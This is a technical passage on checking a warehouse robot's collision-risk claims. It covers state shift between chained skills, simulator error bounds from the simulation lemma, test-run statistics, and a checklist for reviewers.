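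In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) chained three robot-arm kitchen skills in simulation. On their own, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average, so three in a row should succeed about 49% of the time. In the chains, success fell from 88.5% after the first skill to 34.3% after the second and 7.6% after the third. These were the ten worst chains, which Wagh and colleagues selected for their low success rates. Across the whole benchmark, the average relative drop was 45% over one handover and 51% over two.

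They then reset parts of the scene between skills to find the cause. In this experiment the chains succeeded 9.8% of the time without a reset. Resetting the arm raised this only to 13.2%, while resetting everything, including open drawers and objects that earlier skills had moved, raised it to 51.8%. The forklift in the warehouse, like the open drawer, is outside the robot, so a reviewer who compares only the robot's own position at the doorway would probably miss the shift.

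*RoboRecover* (2026) found a milder version of the problem within single tasks. All six policies tested on one benchmark succeeded at least 85% of the time from standard starting states, but none exceeded 64.4% when it had to continue from a disturbed state partway through the task.

The reviewer can't rely on asking the team for the factor, because perhaps nobody knows it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), which is about overloads in power grids, points out that this ratio is unknown when the controller itself causes the shift. It proposes drawing a fresh sample from actual operation.

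For options, the team can save the states where one option ends and start the next option from them. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains robot skills this way, storing the full simulator state at the end of each successful run. It also compares each skill's success rate in the chain with its success rate alone, which is a simple way to detect a shift. The pool has to be large, since 4,062 runs from 50 saved states provide little evidence about other states. The team also has to collect a new pool whenever it changes the preceding option.

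A proof that covers some of the entry states reduces the testing needed, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows for software. Suppose a certificate rules out collisions whenever the forklift starts far from the door, and 90% of entries start there. The average collision probability is at most 0.002 if the probability over the other 10% is at most 0.02. Showing this takes 228 clean runs from those entries instead of 2,301. This saving also depends on the entry distribution. If the uncovered states make up 50% of real entries, the bound on the average is 0.01 again.

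### One-step errors in the fine model

The tests and proofs so far might all have used a simulator. Suppose that for every state and action, the total variation distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one is at most ε = 0.0001. The simulation lemma bounds how much such errors can affect a whole run. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh and prove a tighter version.

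Start both systems in the same state with the same controller. Let P_t(s) be the probability that the real system is in state s after t steps, and Q_t(s) the simulator's probability. Their overlap is

m_t = Σ min(P_t(s), Q_t(s)),

summed over all states, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them. The proof then has three steps:

1. Both systems start in the same state, so m_0 = 1.
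2. From any state, the two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε. At least that share of the existing overlap therefore survives each step, and m_(t+1) ≥ (1 − ε) · m_t.
3. After n steps, m_n ≥ (1 − ε)^n, which is at least 1 − nε.

If we make collision states absorbing, the chance of a collision within n steps equals the chance of being in a collision state at step n. The real and simulated chances therefore differ by at most 1 − m_n, which is at most nε. For 200 steps, this is 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. Adding this raises the bound for the delivery from 0.01 to 0.03, so the model error contributes twice as much as all the options together.

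We can't get a tighter bound from ε alone. If the simulator omits an oil patch that causes a collision with probability 0.0001 at every step, and it predicts no other collisions, the real risk after 200 steps is 0.0198. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with a similar two-state example. They measure ε as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. A reviewer therefore has to check which convention the team used.

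An average error can replace the worst-case error if the average is taken over the right states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the gap as a sum of one-step errors along real runs, while *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states that the policy visits in the model. An average over an earlier controller's runs doesn't meet either paper's requirement.

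### Why five coarse steps don't help

The team might object that its coarse model takes only five steps, so the error should be 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005. But 0.0001 is the error of a fine step, and one-step errors still add up inside an option. Over 40 chained steps they can reach 1 − 0.9999^40, or about 0.004. Over five options, the overlap is at least

(0.9999^40)^5 = 0.9999^200,

which is the same as before. Grouping the steps changes only the order of the multiplication.

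The error does shrink if the team measures whole options on the real robot. The lemma counts every one-step error as if it mattered, but a measurement of complete crossings includes only the errors that change how a crossing ends. If the real end states of each option differ from the predicted ones by at most 0.0005 in total variation, five options add 0.0025 instead of 0.02. The reviewer should check that 0.0005 covers the whole distribution of end states, because Lobel and Parr's version of the lemma for options starts with a separate error for each end state and has to add them up.

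If the team counts collisions in real crossings, the claim doesn't need the error term, because those crossings include the effects that the simulator gets wrong. The table shows how the claim changes if the 0.002 comes from a simulator.

| What the reviewer allows for | Calculation | Bound on collisions per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The team's claim | 5 × 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Up to eight options | 8 × 0.002 | 0.016 |
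| Model error over 200 steps | 5 × 0.002 + 200 × 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Entries up to five times as likely | 5 × 5 × 0.002 | 0.05 |
| All of these | 8 × (5 × 0.002 + 40 × 0.0001) | 0.112 |

Testing on the real robot, starting from entries that occur in real deliveries, would remove both the model error and the factor of 5. To keep eight options within 1%, the team would then need 6,502 clean runs of each of the 34 options. At one step per second and 40 steps per crossing, that is 102 days of continuous driving.

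If the robot only ever makes this one delivery, the team can test it from end to end. A bound of 1% at 99% confidence requires 459 deliveries without a failure, which is under two days of driving even if every delivery uses all 320 steps. Those tests include wrong exits and the real entry states. Analyzing the options separately is worthwhile only if the team reuses the results for many routes or can prove some of the bounds instead of testing them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies a compromise that supplements a small number of real runs with many simulated ones.

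### Checks for a reviewer

The order matters because the later checks use numbers from the earlier ones.

1. Establish what counts as a failure. If successes and collisions don't add up to the number of runs, the team has left out runs that timed out or stopped early.
2. Make sure that each option's model includes collisions on the way. If "collided" isn't one of the end states, the coarse model can't account for them.
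3. Find the largest number of options the controller allows. The sum is too low if the controller has no limit, or if its logs contain longer routes than the planned one.
4. Ask whether each option's bound covers every entry state or only an average. The phrase "from any entry state" beside a number of test runs is a sign of overclaiming.
5. Look for runs that share random seeds, forklift schedules or saved starting states. Collisions that cluster in a few of these groups show that the runs aren't independent.
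6. Compare the test plan and the software version with what the team actually ran. An odd total, such as 2,301 runs plus a later 1,016, suggests that someone extended the test after seeing the results.
7. Recalculate the confidence for all the options together. If each option has its own 99% and the number of options appears nowhere in the calculation, the joint confidence is lower than the team thinks.
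8. Compare test entries with real ones, including the positions of the forklifts. A shift usually shows up as an option that does worse in a chain than alone.
9. Multiply the one-step model error by the number of fine steps. If the team has multiplied it by five, its error term is 40 times too small.
10. Check that nothing has changed since the tests. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that statistical inference from accident-free driving assumes that both the system and the way people use it stay the same. In the warehouse, a new forklift, a new shift pattern or a drift in the logged entry states would each be a reason to test again.
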